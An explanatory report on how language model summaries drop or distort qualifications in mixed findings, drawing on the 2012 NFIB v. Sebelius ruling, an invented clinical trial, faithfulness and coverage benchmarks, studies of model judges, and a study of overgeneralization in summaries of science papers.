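# Do language model summaries keep the qualifications of mixed legal and scientific findings?

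## What a qualification is and how a summary loses it

A qualification is any part of a finding that limits it: its certainty, its scope, its conditions, or the disagreement behind it. Courts and scientists often qualify their findings. A court may uphold a law for one reason after rejecting another, and a clinical trial may miss its main target but still show a benefit elsewhere. Findings like these, which do not point one way throughout, are called mixed findings. People now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize rulings and papers, and the summaries often leave out a result's limits for lack of room.

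The table gives an invented sentence from a ruling and from a paper for each kind of qualification.

| Kind | In a ruling | In a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The statute probably does not reach conduct abroad. | These results suggest that the drug may lower blood pressure. |
| Scope | Our decision concerns only leases signed before 2015. | All the participants were men between 40 and 60. |
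| Condition | The company may resume work if it first files a new safety plan. | The alloy keeps its strength provided the temperature stays below 300 °C. |
| Disagreement | Two of the five judges would have dismissed the appeal. | Two earlier trials found a benefit; ours did not. |

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers certainty, such as "may", "suggest" or "probably". Scope and condition overlap, but scope is the people, cases, times and circumstances that a claim covers, while a condition is something that must happen or hold before the claim applies.

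### How a court can split

An appeal court with several judges decides by vote, and judges who agree on the result may disagree about the reasons. An opinion signed by more than half of all the judges is the majority opinion. Its holding is the legal proposition that the court decides and bases the result on. A judge can also write a separate opinion, which is called a dissent if the judge rejects the result and a concurrence if the judge accepts it, often for different reasons.

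Sometimes most of the judges agree on who wins, but no set of reasons attracts more than half of them. The opinion with the most support is then called a plurality opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decisions Without a Majority* describes the US rule from *Marks v. United States*, which lets later courts take the holding from the position of the justices who agreed with the result on the narrowest grounds. That position is not always the plurality's. The result can also be split, as when an appeal court affirms one part of the decision below, which leaves it standing, and reverses another. In some countries, lawyers call this allowing the appeal in part.

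*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, which the US Supreme Court decided on June 28, 2012, has nearly all of these features. The case concerned the Affordable Care Act of 2010. According to Willamette Law Online's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the act required most Americans to hold health insurance or pay a penalty to the tax authority, a rule known as the individual mandate. The act also required states to open Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes, to all adults under 65 with incomes below 133% of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money. Twenty-six states, several individuals and a business federation sued.

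Congress can pass a law only under a power that the Constitution grants it. The government defended the mandate mainly under the power to regulate interstate commerce and, as a fallback, under the power to tax.

| Question | Answer | Justices who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the commerce power support the mandate? | No | Roberts, writing for himself; Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito, in dissent |
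| Does the taxing power support the mandate? | Yes | Roberts, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan |
| May Congress threaten a state's existing Medicaid money? | No | Roberts, Breyer, Kagan, Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito |
| Does the expansion survive without that threat? | Yes | Roberts, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan |

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the commerce power lets Congress regulate commercial activity that already exists, and does not let it compel people to become active. He then found that the payment worked like a tax. The tax authority collected it, for many people it would cost far less than insurance, and nobody had to have acted knowingly to owe it. (For the purposes of an older statute, which makes people pay a tax before they sue over it, the Court held that the same payment was *not* a tax. Otherwise the suit would have come too early.)

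Five justices thus rejected the commerce argument, but in two opinions, and none of the dissenters joined Roberts. The Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius*, a report of September 2012, adds that the fate of the mandate did not depend on that reasoning, though lower courts might still rely on it. (Congress repealed the penalty in December 2017, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*.) On Medicaid, Swendiman and Baumrucker (2012), in *Selected Issues Related to the Effect of NFIB v. Sebelius*, count seven justices who found the threat coercive and a different group of five who agreed on the remedy. Ginsburg and Sotomayor saw nothing wrong with the threat and joined only the remedy. SCOTUSblog, a news site that follows the Court, records the judgment as "affirmed in part and reversed in part" on its case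 page, *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*.

Even careful lawyers summarized the Medicaid ruling in opposite ways. Willamette Law Online wrote that the Court "refused to uphold the Medicaid expansion". Swendiman and Baumrucker wrote that the Court upheld the expansion and limited the government's power to withhold money. Both go on to explain the coercion point, so a reader of either full text would be well informed. But a state official who read only Willamette's sentence could easily have concluded that the expansion would not go ahead.

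### How two networks misreported the ruling

CNN and Fox News misreported the ruling on the mandate, and no language model was involved. Tom Goldstein, the publisher of SCOTUSblog, interviewed the people concerned and reconstructed the morning almost to the second in *We're getting wildly differing assessments*. Producers for both networks began with the syllabus, the summary at the front of the printed decision. Near the bottom of its second page, they read that Roberts had found the mandate invalid under the commerce power. That was accurate, but the ruling that upheld the mandate as a tax was on the third page. The producers inferred from what they had read that the mandate had been struck down, and told their control rooms so.

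CNN's reporter outside the building kept a hedge, telling viewers that "it appears as if" the justices had struck down the mandate, but the banner under the pictures read "SUPREME CT. KILLS INDIVIDUAL MANDATE" with no hedge. Bloomberg's reporters had turned the page and sent out a correct alert twelve seconds before that banner went up. At 10:15 CNN corrected itself with the statement that "the entire law has been upheld", which was also wrong, because of the ruling on Medicaid. Even a lawyer who had worked on the challengers' side misread the decision in the same way beside a CBS correspondent, and corrected himself twelve seconds later because he had kept reading. Bauder (2012), in *News Outlets Don’t All Get Ruling Right*, reports that several members of Congress then posted the wrong result, perhaps because they had seen it on television.

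Brevity alone does not explain the error. A minute after announcing that the opinion was out, Amy Howe gave both the result and the ground for it in seven words on SCOTUSblog's live page: "The individual mandate survives as a tax" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Fox, CNN blow it in initial calls on Supreme Court healthcare ruling*, 2012).

### A constructed trial

Scientific findings can be mixed in a different way. Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers name a primary outcome, the main result the trial is meant to test, and recruit enough patients to test it. They usually measure secondary outcomes too. A good result on a secondary outcome is weaker evidence, partly because testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. If a drug does nothing and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual significance threshold, there is about a 40% chance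 that at least one will look like a real effect.

In an invented trial, researchers give a fictional drug or a placebo to adults over 65 with type 2 diabetes who have already had a heart attack. The primary outcome is another heart attack, a stroke or death from heart disease, whichever comes first. Hospital admission for heart failure is a secondary outcome.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
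|---|---|---|
| Primary: heart attack, stroke or cardiac death | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.05 |
| Secondary: admission for heart failure | 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.97 |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events happen in two groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.91 means that the event rate was 9% lower among patients on the drug. The confidence interval expresses how uncertain that estimate is. If researchers ran the trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The primary interval runs from a 21% reduction to a 5% increase and includes 1, so the trial has not shown that the drug prevents these events, which researchers call a null result. The drug may still prevent some of them, since the interval also includes a reduction of a fifth. The secondary interval excludes 1, but because the primary result was null, the researchers write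 only that the drug "may reduce" admissions for heart failure.

A faithful short summary could read:

> In adults over 65 with type 2 diabetes and a previous heart attack, the drug did not clearly reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiac deaths. It may reduce hospital admissions for heart failure, a secondary outcome.

Each of these three versions goes wrong in one place:

- **Strengthened.** In adults over 65 with type 2 diabetes and a previous heart attack, the drug did not clearly reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiac deaths. It *reduces* hospital admissions for heart failure, a secondary outcome.
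- **Widened.** In *people with diabetes*, the drug did not clearly reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiac deaths. It may reduce hospital admissions for heart failure, a secondary outcome.
- **Null result omitted.** In adults over 65 with type 2 diabetes and a previous heart attack, the drug may reduce hospital admissions for heart failure.

### Faithfulness and coverage

A reader who checks the paper can find the false word in the strengthened version and the false phrase in the widened one. The version without the null result keeps the hedge and the correct patients and contains nothing false, but it still gives the impression that the trial succeeded.

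Researchers separate these faults with two terms, faithfulness and coverage. A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it. Coverage is the share of the source's important content that the summary includes. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" makes a summary less faithful. Omitting the null result lowers coverage, but the summary can still be completely faithful because the omission adds no false statement.

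The effect of deleting a qualification depends on where it appears. A hedge or a condition is usually part of the sentence it limits, so deleting it changes the claim. A dissent or a null result usually has its own sentence, which can be deleted without changing the sentences around it. Scope can appear either way. "The drug helped men between 40 and 60" is no longer true if it is shortened to "The drug helped people", but a separate sentence about who took part can be deleted without changing the rest of the text.

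Many automatic checks rely on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. To test faithfulness, a program checks whether the source entails each sentence of the summary. "May reduce" does not entail "reduces", so a good check should catch the strengthened version. But every sentence in the version without the null result passes this test. To test coverage, the program has to break the source into atomic facts, which are short single statements such as "the interval for the primary outcome includes 1", and check whether the summary entails each of them. Neither score can replace the other. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) compared a range of automatic metrics and found that coverage metrics did not effectively measure faithfulness, or vice versa.

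Testing for a missing fact is also harder in practice. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) took 80 facts from meeting transcripts, 24 of them qualifications, and for each fact paired a summary that contained it with one that lacked it. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a summary with an omission as more suspect than a summary without one, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the existing kinds of check they tried, an entailment model applied to single facts, scored 0.640.

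Their own method alters the source and leaves the summary alone. They replace the fact with a plausible alternative, for instance "nearly two thirds" for "nearly three quarters", and measure how much less probable the summary becomes in the eyes of a language model:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Here S is the summary, X the original source, X′ the altered source, and ℓ the average log-probability the model assigns to each word or word fragment of the summary. A large drop in ℓ suggests the summary depends on the fact. With several alternatives per fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825. These November 2026 results come from Falcon-7B, Llama-3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, all far older and smaller than the leading models of that month, so researchers should look for tests on newer ones. Part of the signal came from wording alone. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of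 harmless paraphrases, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624.

Evaluators often use a model judge instead, a language model that grades another model's output. In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of notes from medical consultations, with one intact note and one containing a single planted error in each pair (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the intact one when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Fox and colleagues favour the explanation that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better, but the more sensitive of two such methods found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.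 A high mark from a model judge is therefore weak evidence that a summary has kept a dissent or a null result.

Studies that count such failures often compare models by an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Readers can easily mistake this for a ratio of probabilities. Suppose one model overstates the finding in 80 of 100 summaries and another in 40 of 100. The first model overstates twice as often, but the odds are 80 to 20 and 40 to 60, or 4 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 6.

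### Which omissions matter

Every summary has to omit something, so low coverage is not a fault in itself. A workable test is whether restoring the missing content would change what a reader does or concludes. The null result matters by this test, because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the constructed drug would want to know that it had not been shown to prevent heart attacks. In the real case of the networks' error, producers read a true sentence without the one that completed it and concluded the opposite of what the Court had decided.

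Whether an omission matters depends on the reader. Someone who only wants to know whether to buy insurance doesn't need a summary of the 2012 ruling to cover the commerce power, but that may be the most important part of the decision for a lawyer challenging some other compulsory purchase.

To turn the test into a measurement, we need an outside standard of importance. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, separately assesses whether a sentence from the record belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. To assess whether a sentence belongs, it uses summaries that clinicians wrote in the past to estimate the probability that a clinician would include the content. This is practical, but it reproduces clinicians' habitual omissions, which may be numerous. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the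 consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections of notes, missing facts were the most common discrepancy, and some notes recorded a doctor's tentative diagnosis as definite, such as "i think you've got a little contusion."

The alternative is to ask graders directly how much each omission matters, but without guidance they hardly agree. In the same study, two leading models graded the importance of the same details and reached a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A different pair of models reached 0.662 with a written rubric. Anyone who scores omissions in summaries of rulings or trials needs such a rubric, and it has to name the reader and the decision they face.

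## What general faithfulness benchmarks measure and what they miss

A faithfulness benchmark pairs source texts with summaries and records whether each summary is supported by its source. Researchers use these benchmarks to rank models as summarizers and to test automatic checkers against human judgment. Most of the verdicts don't distinguish between kinds of unsupported statement, such as an invented name and a missing "may", and don't account for omissions.

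### The steps of a check

Most checkers work in three steps:

1. Split the summary into sentences, or further into atomic facts.
2. Give each piece, with the source, to an entailment model or a model judge, which returns 1 if the source supports the piece and 0 if it does not.
3. Combine these verdicts into a score for the whole summary, usually their minimum or their mean.

With the minimum, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The mean is the share of sentences that the source supports.

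The table shows how a checker that made no mistakes would judge the four summaries of the constructed trial. For coverage, the checker looks for three facts: who the patients were, the null result on the primary outcome, and the possible reduction in heart failure admissions.

| Summary | Verdict on each sentence | Mean | Minimum | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
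| Strengthened | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Widened | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Null result omitted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |

The version that strengthens "may reduce" to "reduces" gets full marks for coverage because "reduces" entails "may reduce". The version that omits the null result gets full marks for faithfulness, even under the minimum.

Splitting a summary can also separate a claim from its scope. Even in the faithful version, only the first sentence specifies which patients the drug may help, so a judge that sees the second sentence alone cannot tell which patients the claim covers.

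A judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) told their judges to accept a sentence only if the source supports every factual claim in it, and to reject it when in doubt. They also told them that paraphrase is fine and that "only factual content matters". Under the first instruction, a judge should reject "reduces" where the paper says "may reduce", but under the second it could accept the change as a matter of style.

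Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) report in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* that language models used as judges miss a large share of errors in summaries and that fluent writing often misleads them. When first told that a summary is unfaithful, the same models can raise correct objections they would otherwise miss. Koupaee and colleagues therefore have a group of judges debate, with half assigned to argue that the summary is faithful and half that it is unfaithful.

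Some summaries are ambiguous, so there is no single right verdict on whether they are faithful. In one example, Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The sentence is faithful if it means that she spoke after Trump's comments and after Brexit, but unfaithful if it means that Trump had commented on Brexit.

### From SummaC to MSumBench

SummaC (2022) brought together several older sets of rated summaries and tested entailment models on them. AggreFact (2023) did the same with more sets, and LLM-AggreFact (2024) added other kinds of text, such as answers to questions. The older sets used different rating scales, so the compilers converted all the ratings to either consistent or inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues list the conversion rules. In one set, a summary counts as consistent only if every rater gave it the top mark of 5. In another,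 it counts as consistent if most raters found no error.

The conversion discards the reasons for a verdict. One of the older sets recorded the type and severity of each error, and several others let raters mark a claim as only partly supported. LLM-AggreFact counts partly supported claims as unsupported. Raters would probably mark a claim that had lost its scope as partly supported, so the benchmark would count it as an error, but a researcher could not tell it from an invented fact.

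Newer tests have much the same gap. In FaithBench (2025), human raters mark unsupported passages in summaries and classify them as unwanted, benign or questionable. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding uses model judges to decide whether a supplied document supports a long answer. Vectara ranks models by how often its own detector flags their summaries. None of the three has a separate label for lost hedges or widened scope, and a summary that omits a counter-finding can still get full marks on all of them. The FACTS Grounding and Vectara rankings change as new models come out, so a quoted score needs a date.

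MSumBench measures omissions as well as factual errors. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 25 documents from each of six fields: news, medical papers, government reports, bookings, meetings and interviews. They did not include court rulings, though other researchers have tested coverage of legal arguments and have planted errors in holdings. Faithfulness is the percentage of summary sentences without a factual error, and completeness is the percentage of key facts that the summary covers. The scores below are for summaries in English.

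| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.42 | 52.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.95 | 50.87 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.02 | 37.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.18 | 54.81 |
| GPT-4o | 86.10 | 50.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.50 | 39.19 |

The six models' faithfulness scores lie within six points of each other, while their completeness scores vary by almost 18 points. Gemma 2 ranked third for faithfulness but included little more than a third of the key facts. All six models date from 2024 and are far behind those in use in December 2026, so researchers should look for newer tests.

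MSumBench sorts factual errors into four types: content from outside the source, a wrong name or number, a distorted relation between things, and a sentence that contradicts the source. No type specifically covers a lost hedge or a widened scope. A rater could perhaps count changing "may reduce" to "reduces" as a distorted relation, because that type includes misused verbs.

The key facts come from a list of categories for each field. The lists for news and interviews include counter-arguments. The list for medical papers includes research findings, experiments and treatments, but not limitations or conflicting evidence, though a null result could count as a research finding. Min and colleagues derived most of the categories from summaries written by people, so the benchmark, like *OmitEHR*, misses whatever those writers habitually left out.

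The raters were crowdworkers, and they agreed least about factual errors in the medical papers. Their agreement, on a scale interpreted like kappa, was 0.46 for those papers and 0.67 for news.

### One decisive error in ten sentences

Suppose a ten-sentence summary of the constructed trial describes the patients, dose and side effects correctly, but one sentence misstates the primary outcome by claiming that the drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiac deaths.

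Mean = (9 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.9

Minimum = 0

If a second summary reports the main result correctly but gets the drug's manufacturer and the month the trial began wrong, its mean sentence score is 0.8 and its minimum is 0. The mean therefore ranks the dangerous first summary above the harmless second one, and the minimum is the same for both, because neither rule weights sentences by importance.

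Another problem with the minimum is that a judge's mistakes add up in long summaries. If a judge wrongly rejects one true sentence in ten, and its errors are independent, a correct ten-sentence summary passes only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. Under the mean, that summary would score 0.9 on average, the same score a perfect judge gives the summary with the decisive error.

Zhang and colleagues asked which rule human raters follow when they give one verdict on a whole summary. The usual definition of faithfulness implies a strict rule, under which the verdict should equal the minimum of the sentence verdicts. To test this, they had five model judges (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) separately rate every sentence in four collections of summaries that already had human verdicts. They then calculated how strongly the human verdicts correlated with the minimum and with the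 mean of the sentence verdicts. They prove that the minimum must correlate better if raters apply the strict rule and the judge makes few enough errors. If the mean does at least as well, the raters are not applying the strict rule. They call this averaging bias.

They also looked for summaries that had a "faithful" verdict even though all five judges had flagged a sentence. For each collection, they checked the flagged sentences by hand in up to 25 of these summaries.

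| Collection | Summaries | Average number of sentences | Judges for which the mean fitted better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

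The correlations for the mean and the minimum were mostly similar. With the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, they were 0.47 and 0.39 on HaluEval, and they differed by 0.05 or less on the other three collections. But the difference can be small even when the bias is large. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, it was only 0.03 when 60% of the verdicts followed the averaging rule.

The two collections with a uniform result are weaker evidence about human raters than they look. HaluEval's builders assumed that the existing summaries of news articles were faithful and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful ones, so its verdicts do not come from human raters. Zhang and colleagues labelled sentences from AggreFact-Other by hand and found that 54% were fragments or too unclear to judge. Only 4% of the summaries they sampled there mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and the two rules can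 differ only on mixed summaries.

The proof also requires the judges' error rates to be below a threshold, which is 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN. All five estimates are below it, but they are based on 25 summaries, and all five confidence intervals extend above it. The claim that people average, which rests on the correlations, is therefore less well supported than the narrower conclusion from the hand checks that summaries judged "faithful" often contain real errors.

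A further test looked inside single sentences. Zhang and colleagues took sentences that human raters had accepted in MSumBench and in TofuEval, a benchmark of dialogue summaries, and split them into smaller claims. All five judges flagged at least one claim in 9.8% of the accepted MSumBench sentences and 13.9% of those from TofuEval. A check of ten from each confirmed five errors and four errors respectively. Three of the nine are lost or altered qualifications:

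- **Condition.** According to the source, the United States would try once more to restore inspections before any military action. The summary has it possibly acting whatever the outcome of the meetings.
- **Certainty.** The source reports a recommendation to approve a term sheet for a housing site. In the summary, the city *will* provide the land.
- **Scope.** The source gives drug concentrations for two particular laboratory systems. The summary presents them as general.

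Nine cases are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but they show that a checker can lose points on these benchmarks for catching a lost qualification that the human raters missed.

Raters may also defer to a model's verdict when they are shown one, as they were in UniSumEval, an earlier benchmark. When two experts rechecked that benchmark, Min and colleagues found that 95% of the wrong human labels agreed with the model.

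### Summaries that change the framing

Some tests compare a summary with its source as a whole instead of sentence by sentence. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested models from five families and found that summaries changed the framing of the source in 26.42% of cases. Framing here means whether the sentiment of a text is positive, neutral or negative. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. GPT-4o-mini labels the source and the summary separately, and the score is the share of pairs whose labels differ. The sources were product reviews and news interviews.

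In one example, a reviewer praises a tablet's apps and home pages, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary keeps some of the praise, the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this counts as a change of framing. But since the reviewer was returning the tablet, "negative" is arguably the better label for both texts.

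Labelling errors also inflate the count. GPT-4o-mini matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it were equally accurate on summaries and its errors were independent, about 15% of the pairs with no real change would still get different labels. The true figure is probably lower, because a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is too. In the earlier version, most changes were to or from neutral, and few were between positive and negative.

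When a summary changes the framing a lot, the effect on readers can be large. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test with 70 people. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for readers of the original reviews. The researchers describe this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. They picked examples with extreme changes, so the test does not show how much an ordinary summary changes people's decisions.

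The six models were Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5-turbo. All are much weaker than the models people use in December 2026, so the 26.42% is not a reliable estimate of the current rate.

For mixed findings, a sentiment test might catch omissions that a sentence check misses. The constructed trial's full result is roughly neutral, but the version without the null result is positive, so a sentiment test might flag that version even if every sentence passes the sentence check. It would probably miss the version that changes "may reduce" to "reduces", because both are positive.

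*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studies framing in a different sense, as selective emphasis and omission. It measures how often such framing appears in news summaries by 27 models, using 15,499 examples labelled by a jury of models and 320 labelled by experts. Model summaries often had higher rates of framing than human-written ones, and rates were elevated for science and public health. Framing was measured only in the summaries, so the results do not show how often a model introduced framing that its source lacked.

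### Model judges and hedged answers

If model judges prefer confident wording, automatic grading could penalize a summary for the hedges that make it faithful. Lee and colleagues built the EMBER benchmark in 2025 to test judges for this preference. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) reports that Lee's team found that judges mark down answers with phrases such as "I think", both when they grade a single answer and when they compare two.

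Datta and Baitalik repeated the test in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 320 short factual questions, and phrased each answer once with a hedge and once without, for a total of 5,120 items across the four languages. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also saw the reference answer.

In a pilot with 80 items, the judge accepted 95% of the correct answers without a hedge but only 60% of those with one. Clumsy wording, especially in Hindi, caused part of this gap. After Datta and Baitalik rewrote the templates, the judge accepted 99.84% of the correct answers without a hedge and 99.92% of those with one.

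A preference remained when the judge compared two answers, although it was free to declare a tie.

| Pair | Unhedged answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, unhedged incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never preferred a confidently worded wrong answer to a correct one, but when both answers were correct, it nearly always chose the more confidently worded one. The test used only one judge, from 2024, and very short answers, so researchers should repeat it with current models.

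The result only partly applies to summaries. The reference answers in this test were definite, so a hedge added doubt that they did not contain, which was some reason to prefer the answer without it. When a paper's own conclusion is that a drug "may reduce" admissions, the hedge is part of the finding. A judge that recognizes "reduces" as an error should then choose the cautious summary, as it did in the third row, but one that treats the two wordings as equivalent would probably choose the overstated summary, as in the first row.

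Automatic grading of cautious summaries would therefore work better if each summary were scored separately against its source, with an instruction to treat a hedge in the source as part of the claim. If the grading has to use pairs, some should differ only in a hedge that the source contains, to show whether the judge tends to prefer the summary with the hedge or the one without it.

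## Overgeneralized conclusions in 4,900 summaries of science papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether summaries widen the scope of findings, for example by turning a result about certain patients into a claim about everyone. They compared the conclusions in 4,900 summaries from ten models with those in the sources. General benchmarks rarely have a label for this error, so their scores don't measure how often it happens.

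The study began in January 2024 with four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 the researchers added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. All ten are far less capable than the models in use in December 2026.

The models wrote 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts and 600 summaries of 100 full articles. Half of the abstracts came from four medical journals (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*), and half from four journals that cover several sciences, including *Nature* and *Science*. The full articles all reported clinical studies and came from the same medical journals.

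For the abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee used three prompts. In the simple prompt, they only asked for a summary. In the systematic prompt, they told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, wording that had improved accuracy in earlier research. In the accuracy prompt, they told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

### Three kinds of shift

A generic is a present-tense claim about a whole category without a quantity, such as "the drug helps patients". It leaves open whether some, most or all patients benefit. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for generics and two other ways a summary can broaden a result.

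| Shift | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified or limited claim to generic | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, those on aspirin had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than those on enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3). |
| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of one type than avoiding caffeine. | Drinking it "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5). |
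| Description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients who already have heart disease. | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for such patients (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). |

A text with at least one conclusion of these broader kinds counted as generalized, and any other text counted as restricted. Two specialists in corpus analysis and science communication coded every text against criteria they had registered in advance. A third researcher, who did not know which texts were sources and which were summaries, independently coded 100. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95. That is much higher than the 0.46 that crowdworkers reached on factual errors in medical papers for MSumBench, probably because a verb's tense is easier to identify than a factual error.

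### Why doubled odds are not doubled probability

With all models combined, the odds of containing a generalized conclusion were twice as high for summaries as for abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee express this as "twice as likely", which is wrong if "likely" refers to probability, because 108 of the 200 abstracts (54%) contained such a conclusion and doubling that share would exceed 100%.

Odds for the abstracts = 108 / 92 = 1.17

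Doubled odds = 2.35

Probability = 2.35 / (1 + 2.35) = 0.70

Doubling the odds raises the share from 54% to about 70%, which is 1.3 times as high. If the share starts at 20%, doubling the odds raises it to 33%. These figures only illustrate how odds convert to shares, because the study's regression also adjusted for prompt, temperature and repeated tests.

The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of the counts is wider when the odds ratio is large. The paper reports an odds ratio of 39 for LLaMA 3.3, but with the simple prompt, 89 of the model's 100 summaries had a generalized conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 abstracts, or about four and a half times as many.

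### Results by model

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts. The table gives the number of generalized summaries under each prompt, for comparison with the 20 abstracts that were already generalized.

| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
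| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Subtracting 20 from each number gives what Peters and Chin-Yee call overall overgeneralization. It ranges from −1% to 20% for the Claude models and is highest, at 73%, for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt.

This is a net figure, so summaries that narrowed a conclusion cancel out summaries that broadened one. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 wrote 10 summaries that broadened a restricted source and 13 that narrowed a general one, so the 10 overgeneralizations don't show in its net score. Most of the other models wrote few summaries that were narrower than their source. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of the medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3.

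Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models differed significantly from the abstracts and that no Claude model did. The sixth, ChatGPT-4.5, is doubtful because its p-value was 0.047 and the paper's threshold, after correction for multiple tests, was 0.025. The Claude models are also not clearly separated from the rest, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only one fewer generalized summary than ChatGPT-4.5 and twice as many as the abstracts. Utrecht University's announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, relays advice to choose models such as Claude. The results support that advice better for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

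### Were newer models worse?

The paper's claim that newer models overgeneralize more needs care, because the six newer models summarized only the 100 medical abstracts, while the main figures for the four older models cover all 200. Of those 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalized, and only 20 of the 108 were medical. The other 88 must therefore have been among the 100 abstracts from other journals, leaving at most 12 there that could count as overgeneralized by a summary.

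The older models therefore look better on all 200 abstracts than on the 100 medical ones alone. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's net overgeneralization was 16.5% on the full set but 30% on the medical abstracts. On the other 100, the number of generalized conclusions was only three higher in its summaries than in the abstracts, no higher in GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and slightly lower in LLaMA 2's and Claude 2's. Nearly all of the older models' net overgeneralization came from the medical abstracts.

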